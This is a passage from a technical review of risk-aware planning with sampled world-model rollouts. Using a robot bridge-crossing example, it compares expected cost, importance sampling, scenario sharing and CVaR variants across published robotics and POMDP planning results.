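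When Chua and colleagues designed PETS in 2018, they combined four kinds of dynamics model with several ways of predicting future states. The simplest method rolled the mean forward, another fitted a new Gaussian to the simulated states at every step, and others followed separate particles. The tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart, reaching and pushing with a robot arm, and making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run. The choice of model mattered more than the prediction method, and the more advanced methods seemed to offer "only minor improvements". Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best overall, and a single deterministic network did worst.

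Sampling helped more under harder conditions. When Chua and colleagues added noise to the actions in the pole task, planners generally had to include uncertainty in their predictions to perform consistently. In the half-cheetah task, deterministic prediction did badly when the planner looked too far ahead, but sampling still worked. The sampled trajectories spread apart over time, so the distant future has less influence on the choice of action.

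These results fit those of Lutter and colleagues, who found little difference between deterministic and stochastic ensembles on similar tasks. Neither set of benchmarks was built around a separate, much worse possible future that the mean prediction would hide. The results suggest that one prediction is often enough for ordinary simulated control, but they hardly test the case in which Huang recommends sampling.

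*FF-JEPA* (2026) found little benefit from sampling. Its planner predicts an intermediate goal, or subgoal, and then plans towards it. The paper compares a deterministic network that predicts the subgoal with a diffusion model that samples it at random. The diffusion model did better in only one environment, a basement, where the deterministic planner sometimes got stuck against a wall because it kept predicting the same subgoal. A new random sample could free the robot. Sampling one subgoal worked about as well as sampling four or eight, so the benefit came from trying something different at each replanning step. In the other environments, the randomness seemed to do more harm than good.

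*EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result on tasks where the robot can't see its goal at first. A deterministic model may predict a fridge where it usually stood in the training data, even if it's on the other side of this kitchen. The paper's model instead samples several possible views of what lies ahead, and its planner had a success rate up to 22% higher than LeWorldModel's. The planner averages costs over the samples, but part of the gain comes from a bonus for actions whose sampled futures disagree, which encourages the robot to look where the goal might be.

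Such a bonus makes sense when the worst outcome is an observation that yields nothing useful. At the bridge it would reward crossing, because the possible fall makes the samples disagree, while the detour has no uncertainty and would get no bonus. The planner would therefore become more willing to cross as the chance of a fall rose from zero towards one half, unless its cost function gave the fall a large enough penalty to outweigh the bonus.

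## How can a planner that samples futures still miss a rare danger?

A planner that averages sampled costs takes the detour at the bridge only if a fall turns up among its samples. If the danger has probability $p$, then $N$ independent rollouts all miss it with probability

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^N.$$

With fewer than 198 rollouts, a single fall lifts the average above 15, so the planner chooses wrongly exactly when it draws none.

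| Rollouts of the bridge plan | Chance that none contains a fall | Average cost of the route chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85% | 27.6 |
| 50 | 36% | 20.4 |
| 100 | 13% | 17.0 |
| 149 | 5% | 15.7 |

Eight rollouts give an estimate of either 10 or at least 133.75. Over many attempts, the estimates average 29.8, which is the correct value, so the estimate is unbiased, but no single attempt comes close to it.

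To have a 95% chance of sampling an outcome with probability $p$ at least once, a planner needs about $3/p$ rollouts. A one-in-10,000 danger therefore requires about 30,000 rollouts of every plan. Small samples can also make a planner too cautious. If the bridge failed only once in 1,000 crossings, the robot should cross, but 9.5% of the time a sample of 100 rollouts would include a fall, and the planner would choose the detour. That choice is worse than crossing by about 4 units per trip.

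### How many futures are enough?

*DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) presents a planner for partially observable problems that uses a fixed set of $K$ sampled futures, called scenarios. Each scenario has a starting state drawn from the belief and a list of random numbers that determine every later chance event. The planner searches for the policy that does best over all $K$ scenarios together. A full search tree has on the order of $|A|^D |Z|^D$ nodes, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $|Z|$ the number of possible observations and $D$ the search depth. DESPOT's tree has only about $|A|^D K$ nodes, because it includes only the observations that occur in the scenarios.

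Ye and colleagues prove that a modest $K$ is enough if some simple policy is nearly optimal, and they found that 500 scenarios can work well on some very large problems. It would be easy to read this as a guarantee against missing rare dangers. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, state the underlying bound in a more general form. With probability at least $1-\tau$, every policy $\pi$ in the search satisfies

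$$V_\pi \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}\hat{V}_\pi - \frac{R_{\max} W_{\max}}{(1+\alpha)(1-\gamma)} \cdot \frac{\ln(4/\tau) + |\pi| \ln(KD|A||Z|)}{\alpha K}.$$

Here $V_\pi$ is the policy's true value (higher is better), $\hat{V}_\pi$ is its estimate from the scenarios, $|\pi|$ is the number of decision points in the policy, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. We may choose any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. $W_{\max}$ equals 1 for ordinary sampling.

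The error term grows with $R_{\max}$, the largest possible reward in one step. To apply the bound to the bridge, we can subtract each cost from 1,000, so that a safe crossing earns 990, the detour 985 and a fall 0. If the scenarios contain no falls, the bridge scores 990, which is 19.8 too high. With $K = 500$ and $\tau = 0.05$, the bound allows an overestimate of about 380. Ruling out an error of 19.8 would take roughly 350,000 scenarios under the bound, although 149 are enough in practice. The bound is this loose for a single rare loss because it has to cover every policy and every distribution of rewards at once.

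Faster simulation helps to some extent. *HyP-DESPOT* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2018) runs the tree search on several processor cores and the simulations on a graphics chip, which made planning up to several hundred times faster than with the original DESPOT algorithm. That could make 149 rollouts per plan feasible, but sampling a danger a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as many.

### Drawing the danger on purpose

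Importance sampling draws the serious outcomes more often than they really occur and then gives each one less weight. If $p(s)$ is an outcome's true probability, $q(s)$ is the probability with which the planner draws it and $f(s)$ is its cost, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(s_i)\, \frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}, \qquad s_i \sim q.$$

Suppose the planner draws a failed bridge half the time. A fall then has weight $0.02/0.5 = 0.04$ and a safe crossing has weight $0.98/0.5 = 1.96$. The estimate is still correct on average:

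$$0.5 \times 0.04 \times 1{,}000 + 0.5 \times 1.96 \times 10 = 20 + 9.8 = 29.8.$$

Eight samples now miss the failure only 0.4% of the time. The estimate they give is also much less noisy, because each sample contributes either 40 or 19.6, while an ordinary sample contributes 1,000 or 10. Reaching the same accuracy with ordinary samples would take about 1,500 of them.

The best possible $q$ is proportional to $|f(s)|\,p(s)$. For the bridge, this means drawing a failure 67% of the time, and every weighted sample then equals 29.8. But computing that distribution requires knowing the expected cost, which is what the planner is trying to estimate.

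Luo and colleagues added importance sampling to DESPOT and tested it on a variant of a classic puzzle. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent gains 10 points for opening the other one. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. In the variant, the tiger is behind the right-hand door with probability 0.01 instead of 0.5, and opening that door when the tiger is there loses 10,000 points. The importance distribution put the tiger there 60% of the time. The new planner was close to optimal with 32 scenarios, while plain DESPOT was still worse with 500.

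That last result may seem odd, since 500 ordinary draws miss a 1% event less than 1% of the time. A likely reason is that the danger becomes less probable as the agent gathers evidence. After one sound from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the right drops to about 0.18%. Opening the right-hand door is still a bad choice, with an expected reward of about −7.8, but 500 draws from the new belief miss the tiger 41% of the time.

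Each planner had one second per step on several other tasks. The results below are from planners using 500 scenarios, and higher rewards are better. Only one of the two versions of importance sampling divides the weights by their total.

| Task | Rare, serious event | Plain DESPOT | Importance sampling | With rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger variant | Opening the door on the tiger (−10,000) | −2.20 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
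| Aircraft avoidance | Collision (−1,000) | −1.05 | −0.87 | −0.44 |
| Mine clearing | Stepping on a mine (−1,000) | −11.09 | −3.45 | −3.69 |
| Rock collecting | None | 18.37 | 18.30 | 18.68 |

Importance sampling made little difference to rock collecting, as expected. Rescaling the weights often reduces the noise, but it introduces some bias and isn't always the better choice. For example, if one of eight importance samples at the bridge is a fall, the rescaled estimate is 12.9, and the robot crosses.

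Somebody still has to choose $q$. Luo and colleagues learned it from 50,000 simulations run in advance with plain DESPOT. They grouped similar states and gave more weight to those from which the later reward was large in size or highly variable:

$$q(s) \propto p(s)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[v \mid s]^2 + \operatorname{Var}(v \mid s)},$$

where $v$ is the total reward from state $s$ onwards. For the tiger puzzle, the square root is about 5 for the common state and 756 for the rare one, which gives the 60%. But those simulations used ordinary sampling, so they had to come across the danger by chance. At one in 100, 50,000 runs would start with the tiger on the right about 500 times. At one in a million, there is a 95% chance that they would never do so. *iX-BSP* (2021) also objects that the distribution comes from offline computation and is specific to each case.

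The theorem shows that the method remains sound with importance sampling, but not that importance sampling improves it. $W_{\max}$, the largest weight that a sampled future can have, is never below 1, so the bound can only get looser. $W_{\max}$ is 1.96 for the bridge and would be about 840 after ten steps with the same largest weight at each step. The reasons to use importance sampling are its lower variance and the experimental results.

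### Building the pessimism into the prediction

Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues (2022), in *RAP*, move the work from planning to training. They start with a model that predicts how a pedestrian or another driver will move. They then train an extra network to shift its predictions towards those that would be costly for the robot's current plan. The planner averages the cost of the shifted predictions without any weights. The training target is

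$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[J] = \mathcal{R}_p(J, \sigma),$$

where $J$ is the cost, $p$ is the original prediction and $q$ the shifted one. $\mathcal{R}_p$ is a risk measure such as CVaR, and $\sigma$ sets how cautious it is. Many distributions would satisfy this equation, so the training also keeps $q$ as close to $p$ as it can.

At $\sigma = 0.95$, CVaR averages the worst 5% of outcomes. For the bridge, these are the 2% of crossings that end in a fall and another 3% that are safe, with an average cost of 406. A shifted model would have to draw a fall 40% of the time to match this average, and eight samples would then miss a fall only 1.7% of the time. The planner gets 406 rather than the expected cost of 29.8 because nothing corrects for the extra falls. Importance sampling estimates the same expected cost more efficiently, whereas the shifted model deliberately changes what the planner minimises.

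In a simple test, a pedestrian crossed the road in front of a robot car, walking slowly or quickly with equal probability. The car would hit a slow walker and pass safely behind a fast one. At $\sigma = 0.95$, the shifted model predicted the slow walk far more often than the original did. This shows that the shift goes in the right direction, but not that it can make a rare outcome appear more often, because the dangerous outcome already had a 50% probability. The method also estimates $\mathcal{R}_p$ during training by ordinary sampling from the original model. Finding a rare event therefore still takes many draws, but the planner no longer has to make them while the car is moving.

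### Choosing the luckiest rollout

The pseudocode in Huang's VJEPA paper samples only one future per plan, so it can choose a risky plan because that one future happened to go well. Suppose 50 candidate plans cross the bridge. Each crossing scores 10 with probability 0.98, so the planner is virtually certain to find one that beats the detour. It would still do so 99.5% of the time if the bridge failed in nine crossings out of ten. Trying more plans makes this worse, because it gives the planner more chances to find a lucky crossing. The procedure approaches the lowest cost that any plan could achieve with good luck, although Huang presents it as an approximation to minimising expected cost.

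Averaging several rollouts of each plan, as the paper's text proposes, removes the worst of the problem, but some of it remains whenever a planner compares many noisy scores. The best-scoring option tends to be one whose errors happened to favour it, so it usually turns out worse than its score. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse.

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar error in planners built on transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. These planners treat states, actions and rewards as one sequence. In the paper's example, one action leads to a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability, and another leads to 6 or 4. The second action is better because its average reward is 5, compared with 0 for the first. A planner called Trajectory Transformer extends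 the sequence step by step and keeps the continuations with the highest predicted return. It picks the first action because one continuation contains the 10, in effect treating a chance outcome as something it can choose.

A second design, Decision Transformer, also picks the first action. Its user specifies a target return, typically the highest in the data, and it picks the action most likely to reach that target. Here the target is 10, which only the first action can yield. Villaflor and colleagues instead train separate models for the driver and the surrounding traffic, then choose the behaviour whose worst predicted outcome is best. They also cite earlier work on chess in which a planner that treated its opponent as part of the environment played catastrophically worse than one that modelled two players.

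### Giving every plan the same luck

A planner can also reduce the effect of luck by testing all its plans on the same random numbers. In the bridge example, it could draw a number between 0 and 1 for each rollout and have the bridge fail if the number is below 0.02. If every crossing plan uses the same list of numbers, the bridge fails in the same rollouts for all of them.

| Rollouts per plan | Chance that one given crossing beats the detour | Chance that at least one of 50 does, separate draws | Chance that at least one of 50 does, shared draws |
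|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | Almost 100% | 98% |
| 8 | 85% | Almost 100% | 85% |
| 100 | 13% | 99.9% | 13% |
| 500 | 0.3% | 12% | 0.3% |

With separate draws for each plan, a planner that searches 50 crossings will almost always find one whose rollouts all miss the fall, even with 100 rollouts per plan. Using the same draws for every plan keeps the chance of a miss from growing with the number of plans searched. It doesn't reduce that chance for a single plan, so eight rollouts still miss the fall 85% of the time.

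DESPOT and CoLaP, the planner from Chowdhury and colleagues, both compare candidate plans using shared sets of random numbers. CoLaP improves its candidates over 15 rounds of search, and tests all the candidates in a round on the same eight sets before drawing new ones for the next round. A whole search uses 120 sets, but this differs from averaging over 120 rollouts. If crossing carried a 2% risk of a fall, 85% of the rounds would contain no fall, and each of those rounds would push the search towards crossing.

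Sharing scenarios across plans also works less well when different plans depend on different random numbers. Suppose each minute has an independent 10% chance of a gust of wind, and a robot can choose one of ten minutes in which to cross a ledge. With eight shared scenarios, a particular minute has a 43% chance of having no gust in any of them. There is a 99.6% chance that at least one of the ten minutes has no gust in any scenario, and the planner will then choose such a minute, although the real risk is 10% whichever minute it picks.

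Ye and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the scenarios. They subtract a penalty for the policy's size from its score, so a complicated policy must do clearly better than a simple one. The penalty wouldn't help on the ledge, where every plan is equally simple. Scoring the chosen plan again on new random numbers would give an unbiased estimate of its cost.

A planner can also be too optimistic if it solves each scenario separately. Hindsight optimization, a method Ye and colleagues discuss, finds the best plan for each scenario and averages the resulting costs. Suppose that, before reaching the bridge, the robot must choose between the road to the bridge and a third route that costs 12. In the 98% of scenarios where the bridge holds, the best plan crosses it at a cost of 10. In the other 2%, it takes the detour at a cost of 15. The average is 10.1, so the method chooses the road to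 the bridge. But when the robot arrives, it can't tell which scenario it is in, and its best option is the detour, at a cost of 15. According to Ye and colleagues, this method and its relatives have still done well in planning competitions.

### Dangers the model never learned

More rollouts help only if the model is right. If the model assigns zero probability to a fall, even importance sampling can't reveal the danger, because any fall it deliberately samples gets a weight of zero.

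The formula for missed samples also applies to training data. A danger that occurs in one in 10,000 crossings has a 61% chance of being absent from 5,000 recorded crossings. An ensemble offers little protection, since all its networks learn from the same recordings. Suppose each of five networks trains on its own resampling of the data, drawn with replacement and as large as the original. An event that occurs once in the data is missing from about 37% of the resamplings, so on average about three of the five networks train on it. If the event is absent from the data, none of them do. The networks may still disagree in unfamiliar situations, which would show that data is lacking but not what could go wrong.

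Chowdhury and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem. Moments just before a possible fall were rare in their recordings, so they repeated those moments until they made up half of the sequences used to train CoLaP's sampler. They selected the moments by the agent's position, regardless of what happened next. Repeating approaches to the bridge in this way leaves the share that end in a fall at 2%, whereas repeating only the falls until they made up half the data would teach the model that the bridge fails half the time. But the simulator supplied the positions. On a real robot, someone would have to know in advance where the dangerous places are.

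Training the sampler on separate episodes guards against memorised outcomes, but it is a drawback when failures are rare, since the sampler and the world model are each trained on only some of them. This was not a problem here because the simulated arm broke in 15.5% of the recorded episodes on one task and 21.6% on another, so 5,000 episodes contain hundreds of failures. If the chance per episode were one in 10,000, they would probably contain none.

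If the recordings lack dangerous events, another option is to generate them. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) start with a traffic model trained on driving logs, in which aggressive cut-ins and coordinated blocking are uncommon. They retrain it so that one or two selected vehicles try to make the planner do badly, while the rest drive normally. The planner then learns to cope with this traffic, while a constraint keeps its ordinary driving close to what it was before. The selected vehicles can use only movements already in the model's vocabulary. Because the method looks for harmful events, it also can't determine how often they happen on real roads, and a planner needs that frequency to compute an expected cost.

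### Are the small probabilities right?

A model can include the fall and still get its probability wrong. Suppose the bridge is worth crossing only if it fails less than about 0.5% of the time. If the model predicts 0.4% when the true rate is 2%, the robot will take the wrong route. Sampling more futures would not help, because the planner's estimate would converge to the model's 0.4%. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 real crossings without a fall.

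The tests of CoLaP's sampler are too coarse to show how well it estimates small risks. To compare the sampled share of falls with the real one, Chowdhury and colleagues put all the moments with no sampled falls in one group and divided the rest into four groups, the lowest of which ran from 0 to 25%. This puts a 2% risk in the same group as a 20% one. Each share also came from 64 draws, and when the risk is 2%, that many draws will include no falls 27% of the time.

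One published result is also hard to reconcile with good calibration. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a fall, 0 for none), so lower is better. On the thin-ice task, the paper reports a fall rate of 1.2% and a Brier score of 0.057 for the sampler. Predicting zero every time would score 0.012, and no well-calibrated forecast can score worse than that. Either the fall rate is misreported or the predicted shares are badly off on this task. The sampler's scores on the other three tasks, from 0.014 to 0.043, are all slightly better than predicting zero.

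### From one future to 32

Chowdhury and colleagues also varied the number of futures sampled per plan. Going from one to eight raised success on four tasks from 70.1% to 91.4%. Success then fell to 90.4% with 16 futures and 87.9% with 32, and they settled on eight.

Eight futures suit hazards that strike in about half of all crossings, since they would all miss the danger only 0.4% of the time. If a hazard strikes in 2% of crossings, even 32 futures would miss it 52% of the time. The decline after eight futures is harder to explain. It was larger without branching, from 88.9% with eight futures to 80.0% with 32, which is unlikely to be due to chance over 800 episodes. Sampling noise can't be the whole reason, because sampling more futures reduces that noise. The larger sample may have followed the model's own errors more closely, but the paper doesn't test this.

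In a separate test, the researchers changed how often a typical crossing failed without retraining any part of the system.

| Task | Chance that a crossing fails | One predicted future | CoLaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin ice | 25% | 92.0% | 99.5% |
| Thin ice | 50% (as in training) | 77.5% | 99.5% |
| Thin ice | 75% | 70.5% | 93.5% |
| Arm near a narrow patch | 25% | 86.5% | 98.0% |
| Arm near a narrow patch | 50% (as in training) | 67.5% | 92.0% |
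| Arm near a narrow patch | 75% | 50.0% | 87.5% |

CoLaP did better at every setting, even though its sampler still predicted falls at the training rate, so the method tolerates a moderate error in the probability. None of these hazards is rare, and the test would be hard to extend to a rare one. With a 2% chance of falling, 200 episodes would contain about four falls even if the agent crossed the ice every time, and a sampler trained on crossings that fail half the time would predict about 25 times as many falls as actually occur.

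## How should the costs of the sampled futures be combined?

After simulating its candidate plans, a planner has a list of costs for each one and needs a single score per plan to choose between them. So far, that score has been the average. Other rules give more weight to high-cost rollouts, and a planner can switch between rules without drawing new samples.

Let $C$ be the total cost of a random rollout of a plan, and let $C_1, \dots, C_N$ be the costs of $N$ sampled rollouts, with average $\bar{C}$.

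| Rule | Score under the model | Estimate from $N$ samples |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}[C]$ | $\bar{C}$ |
| Mean plus variance penalty | $\mathbb{E}[C] + \lambda \operatorname{Var}(C)$ | $\bar{C} + \frac{\lambda}{N-1} \sum_i (C_i - \bar{C})^2$ |
| Exponential (entropic) cost | $\frac{1}{\theta} \ln \mathbb{E}[e^{\theta C}]$ | $\frac{1}{\theta} \ln\big(\frac{1}{N} \sum_i e^{\theta C_i}\big)$ |
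| Limit on failures | $P(\text{failure}) \le \delta$ | Share of rollouts that fail $\le \delta$ |
| CVaR at level $\alpha$ | $\min_w \big\{ w + \frac{1}{\alpha} \mathbb{E}[(C - w)^+] \big\}$ | $\min_w \big\{ w + \frac{1}{N\alpha} \sum_i (C_i - w)^+ \big\}$ |
| Worst case | Highest possible cost | $\max_i C_i$ |

The formula for CVaR comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) uses it with the same estimator. The term $(x)^+$ equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the best $w$ is the cost at which the worst fraction $\alpha$ begins. If $N\alpha$ is a whole number, the estimate is the average of the $N\alpha$ highest costs. With importance sampling, each sample's weight replaces the $1/N$.

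Raising $\lambda$ or $\theta$, or lowering $\delta$ or $\alpha$, makes the planner more cautious. CVaR equals the expected cost at $\alpha = 1$ and approaches the worst-case cost as $\alpha$ shrinks toward 0.

Here are the bridge's scores with $\lambda = \theta = 0.01$ and $\delta = \alpha = 0.05$. The detour always costs 15, so it scores 15 under every rule that gives a score, and it never fails.

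| Rule | Bridge, if a fall costs 1,000 | Bridge, if a fall costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 29.8 | 13.8 |
| Mean plus variance penalty | 221.9 | 20.9 |
| Exponential cost | 609.0 | 20.8 |
| Limit on failures | 2%, allowed | 2%, allowed |
| CVaR | 406 | 86 |
| Worst case | 1,000 | 200 |

The CVaR of 406 is again the average over the 2% of crossings that end in a fall and another 3% that are safe.

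The bridge meets a 5% limit on failures however much a fall costs. The limit also doesn't rank the plans that meet it, so the planner needs a second criterion. If that criterion is the cost of a successful trip, the planner takes the bridge, which costs 10 compared with 15 for the detour. If it is the expected cost, the planner takes the detour and the limit has no effect.

A variance penalty has a different flaw in that it penalizes unexpectedly low costs as well as high ones. Suppose a ferry costs 14 nine times out of ten and is otherwise free, so that it is always cheaper than the detour. Its mean cost is 12.6 and its variance is 17.64. At $\lambda = 0.2$ it scores 16.1, so the planner takes the detour. Exponential cost can't make this mistake, because it ranks plans by the average of $e^{\theta C}$, which is an expected cost that gives bad outcomes more weight.

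None of these rules helps if no sample includes a fall, because every rule that produces a score then gives the bridge a 10.

### Correcting an estimate or adding caution

When a fall costs 1,000, a single-trajectory planner fails to minimize expected cost, which is its own objective, because it underestimates the expected cost of the bridge. Averaging the costs of enough sampled futures corrects the estimate, so the planner chooses the detour even without any added risk aversion.

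When a fall costs 200, the bridge has a lower average cost than the detour, 13.8 against 15, but a CVaR planner still takes the detour at any $\alpha$ below 0.76. Over a thousand trips, this avoids about twenty falls but raises the total cost by about 1,200, even after counting the 200 saved on each fall. That is an extra 60 per fall avoided, so the detour makes sense only if avoiding a fall is worth at least 260 to the robot's owner, rather than the 200 the planner was given.

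An experiment that replaces a single-trajectory planner with a CVaR planner changes both the number of futures considered and how their costs are combined. Only a comparison with a planner that averages costs over the same samples can show whether the extra caution helped.

### The price of looking at the tail

Estimating CVaR uses fewer of the samples than estimating expected cost. With 100 rollouts and $\alpha = 0.05$, it averages the five highest costs. Each of the first five falls among the rollouts adds 198 to the estimated CVaR, while each fall adds 9.9 to the estimated expected cost, so the sampling error for CVaR is twenty times as large. With fewer than 20 rollouts, the CVaR estimate is the highest cost in the sample.

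Errors in the model grow by the same factor. If two cost distributions lie within a range of width $\Delta$ and their cumulative probabilities never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, their CVaRs differ by at most $\Delta\varepsilon/\alpha$, according to a bound used by Pariente and Indelman. For the bridge, overstating the failure probability by one percentage point raises the expected cost by 9.9 and CVaR at 0.05 by 198, which is the largest difference the bound allows.

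The larger error doesn't always change the decision. With 100 rollouts, a planner using either rule rejects the original bridge if it samples at least one fall and accepts it otherwise. The choice of rule matters more for safer bridges. If a fall costs 1,000, the bridge has a lower expected cost than the detour when it fails less than about 0.5% of the time, but a lower CVaR at 0.05 only when it fails less than about 0.025% of the time, or one crossing in 4,000. A bridge that fails once in 1,000 crossings has an expected cost of 10.99 and a CVaR of 29.8, so the CVaR planner takes the detour, which costs 4 more on average.

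The model then has to be accurate at much smaller probabilities. Suppose the true failure rate is one in 10,000 but the model predicts one in 2,000. An expected-cost planner crosses with either figure. A CVaR planner would cross if given the true rate, but takes the detour when given the model's prediction. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.025% (one in 4,000) would require observing about 12,000 crossings without a fall.

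### Plans that later look wrong

A planner that minimises the CVaR of the whole trip can also choose a plan at the start that it would reject partway through. Suppose a fall costs 200, and the robot has to cross a field before it reaches the river. In 5% of trips its battery fails in the field, which costs 2,000, but a replacement lets it continue.

At the start, the worst 5% of trips are exactly those with a battery failure. Their average cost is 2,013.8 with the bridge and 2,015 with the detour, so the robot plans to use the bridge. By the time it reaches the river, it knows whether the battery failed, and the cost of a failure has already been incurred or avoided. The worst 5% of outcomes for the rest of the trip now includes the falls. Their average cost is 86 with the bridge and 15 with the detour, so the robot switches to the detour.

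This reversal, which economists call time inconsistency, can happen without any surprising event. It particularly affects planners that replan, because they don't carry out the plan whose risk they calculated. A planner that minimises expected cost would compare 13.8 with 15 at both points and keep to the bridge. Exponential cost also avoids the problem if the planner adds up the costs, because a cost already incurred only multiplies every remaining score by the same factor before the logarithm is taken.

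### Whole trips, nested tails and single steps

The usual remedy is to apply CVaR repeatedly, working backwards from the end. If $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $V_{t+1}$ is the score of everything after it, nested CVaR is

$$V_t = c_t + \operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha[V_{t+1}].$$

In the battery example, the planner first makes the choice at the river, where the detour has a cost of 15 and the alternative 86. It then plans the field assuming it will take the detour, so it has no reason to change the plan later.

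Pariente and Indelman (2026) observe that nested CVaR, as planners for partially observable problems use it, still averages the immediate cost over the belief. They propose applying CVaR there instead and averaging over the future:

$$V_t = \operatorname{CVaR}_{\alpha,\; x \sim b_t}[c(x, a_t)] + \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}].$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state and $b_t$ is the belief. Both formulas omit the discount on later costs. An existing planner can adopt this per-step rule by changing only its cost calculation, because the rest of the recursion stays the same.

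These rules can give very different scores to the same risk. For the cases below, $\alpha = 0.05$:

| Situation | CVaR of the total cost | Nested CVaR | Per-step CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge may already have failed, and the robot pays as it crosses | 406 | 29.8 | 406 |
| The bridge is intact but may collapse, and the robot pays in the next state, which it can see | 406 | 406 | 29.8 |
| The robot loses 1,000 only if two visible 2% mishaps happen in turn | 8 | 160 | 0.4 |

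Per-step CVaR accounts for the tail risk from what the robot can't see now, but it averages over accidents that the robot will see before it incurs their cost. Pariente and Indelman acknowledge that the rule doesn't directly control the tail of the total cost. Nested CVaR tends to overweight rare accidents, because it averages over only the worst 5% again at every stage. In the last row, it treats an accident with a probability of 0.0004 as though the probability were 0.16. The error bound for nested methods also grows by a factor of $1/\alpha$ for every remaining step.

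### Results from per-step and nested planning

Pariente and Indelman added each rule to two existing planners and ran 500 episodes per task with $\alpha = 0.1$. One of those planners, POMCPOW, searches a tree of actions and observations. With it, the average number of dangerous events per episode was:

| Task | Expected cost | Nested CVaR | Per-step CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation past obstacles | 2.28 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
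| Pushing an object past an obstacle | 2.79 | 2.18 | 1.66 |
| Pursuit with dangerous areas | 4.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| PacMan with two ghosts | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Both tail rules reduced danger on every task with this planner, but per-step CVaR also lowered success on the pushing task, where the object's route to the goal passes close to the obstacle. The robot reached the goal in only 33% of episodes with per-step CVaR, compared with 64% for expected cost and 71% for nested CVaR. Pariente and Indelman attribute the low success rate to the choice of $\alpha$ and suggest that intermediate values would trade some safety for more success.

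In the pursuit task, caution changed the planner's objective. Each step in a dangerous area earned 10 points with probability 0.9 and lost 90 with probability 0.1. The average was zero, so minimising expected cost did not steer the planner away from the area. Per-step CVaR lowered the average return from −1.0 to −4.3 but raised the average return in the worst tenth of episodes from −83.2 to −11.5.

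The navigation result needs a different explanation, because per-step CVaR also improved the average return there, from −104.1 to −23.3. No planner can beat a perfect expected-cost planner on average return, so POMCPOW's plans must have been far from the best by its own criterion, possibly because all the planners' settings were tuned to minimise a tail measure. The result therefore doesn't show that aversion to risk was needed.

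The paper's main performance measure was per-step CVaR, calculated from each planner's own belief, which favours the method designed to minimise it. In PacMan, nested CVaR achieved the best CVaR of the total return, at −41.6, compared with −42.7 and −45.5 for the per-step planners, although the paper states that per-step planners were best on this measure in every environment.

In *Beyond Expected Values*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) apply nested CVaR to Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly simulates sequences of actions and concentrates on the promising ones. Such planners usually store only each action's average return, so they can't distinguish an action that always earns 5 from one that earns 10 or 0 with equal chance. The paper's two planners, CATSO and PATSO, store a distribution of returns instead. CATSO sorts returns into a grid of fixed values, while PATSO keeps the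 sampled values and merges neighbours when memory runs out. The theoretical bound divides the errors from the grid or the merging by the CVaR level, so more cautious planning, which uses a lower level, again requires a more precise distribution.

The researchers ran each planner with 50 random seeds, then simulated its recommendations 200 times per seed. The table gives the average number of catastrophes per 200 runs and includes UCT, a standard tree search, for comparison.

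| Task | UCT | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure hunt | 119.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Road network | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Shortcut beside a cliff | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeated betting | 21.1 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| Maze with a guard | 61.7 | 1.3 | 0 |

The treasure hunt best shows how much average return a tail rule can give up, although it also looks like the clearest success. The safe choice returns 2, while the risky one returns 500 with probability 0.4 and −10 otherwise. UCT's failure rate of 60% implies that it always took the risk, for an average return of about 194. CATSO and PATSO took the certain 2 instead, because the worst quarter of risky attempts all return −10. Whether this is sensible depends on how bad a loss of 10 is, which the "catastrophe" count doesn't measure.

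On the road network, PATSO had no catastrophes, but CATSO had no fewer than UCT. Trinh and colleagues also evaluated the planners on the CVaR of the whole trip, although the planners used a nested objective. The gains on most tasks show that the two objectives often agree, at least on small problems built around one risky choice. Of the five tasks, the cliff is the most similar to the bridge, with a 2% chance of a fall at each windy square.

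### CVaR in the two main experiments

In Huang's navigation test of MDN-VJEPA, planning with the expected cost instead of the mean trajectory cut collisions from 55.6% to 0.25%. Using CVaR instead of the expected cost cut them only a little further.

| Rule | Collisions | Path length | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.25% | 1.163 | 1.183 |
| CVaR at level 0.90 | 0.16% | 1.167 | 1.180 |
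| At most 5% failures | 0.95% | 1.163 | 1.238 |
| Expected cost with the true simulator | 0.18% | 1.162 | 1.177 |

A level of 0.90 presumably means the worst 10% of outcomes. Huang gave the CVaR planner 512 samples per action and the expected-cost planner 128, so part of the small gain may come from better estimates. The last row supports this explanation, because expected cost with accurate predictions had nearly the same collision rate without extra caution. The difference in average cost between the first two rows is also smaller than its variation between training runs.

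The 5% limit led to nearly four times as many collisions as the expected cost did. The lowest-cost actions already satisfied the limit, so the planner was presumably minimising path length among the actions the limit allowed. That objective does not favour a lower collision rate once an action is below 5%.

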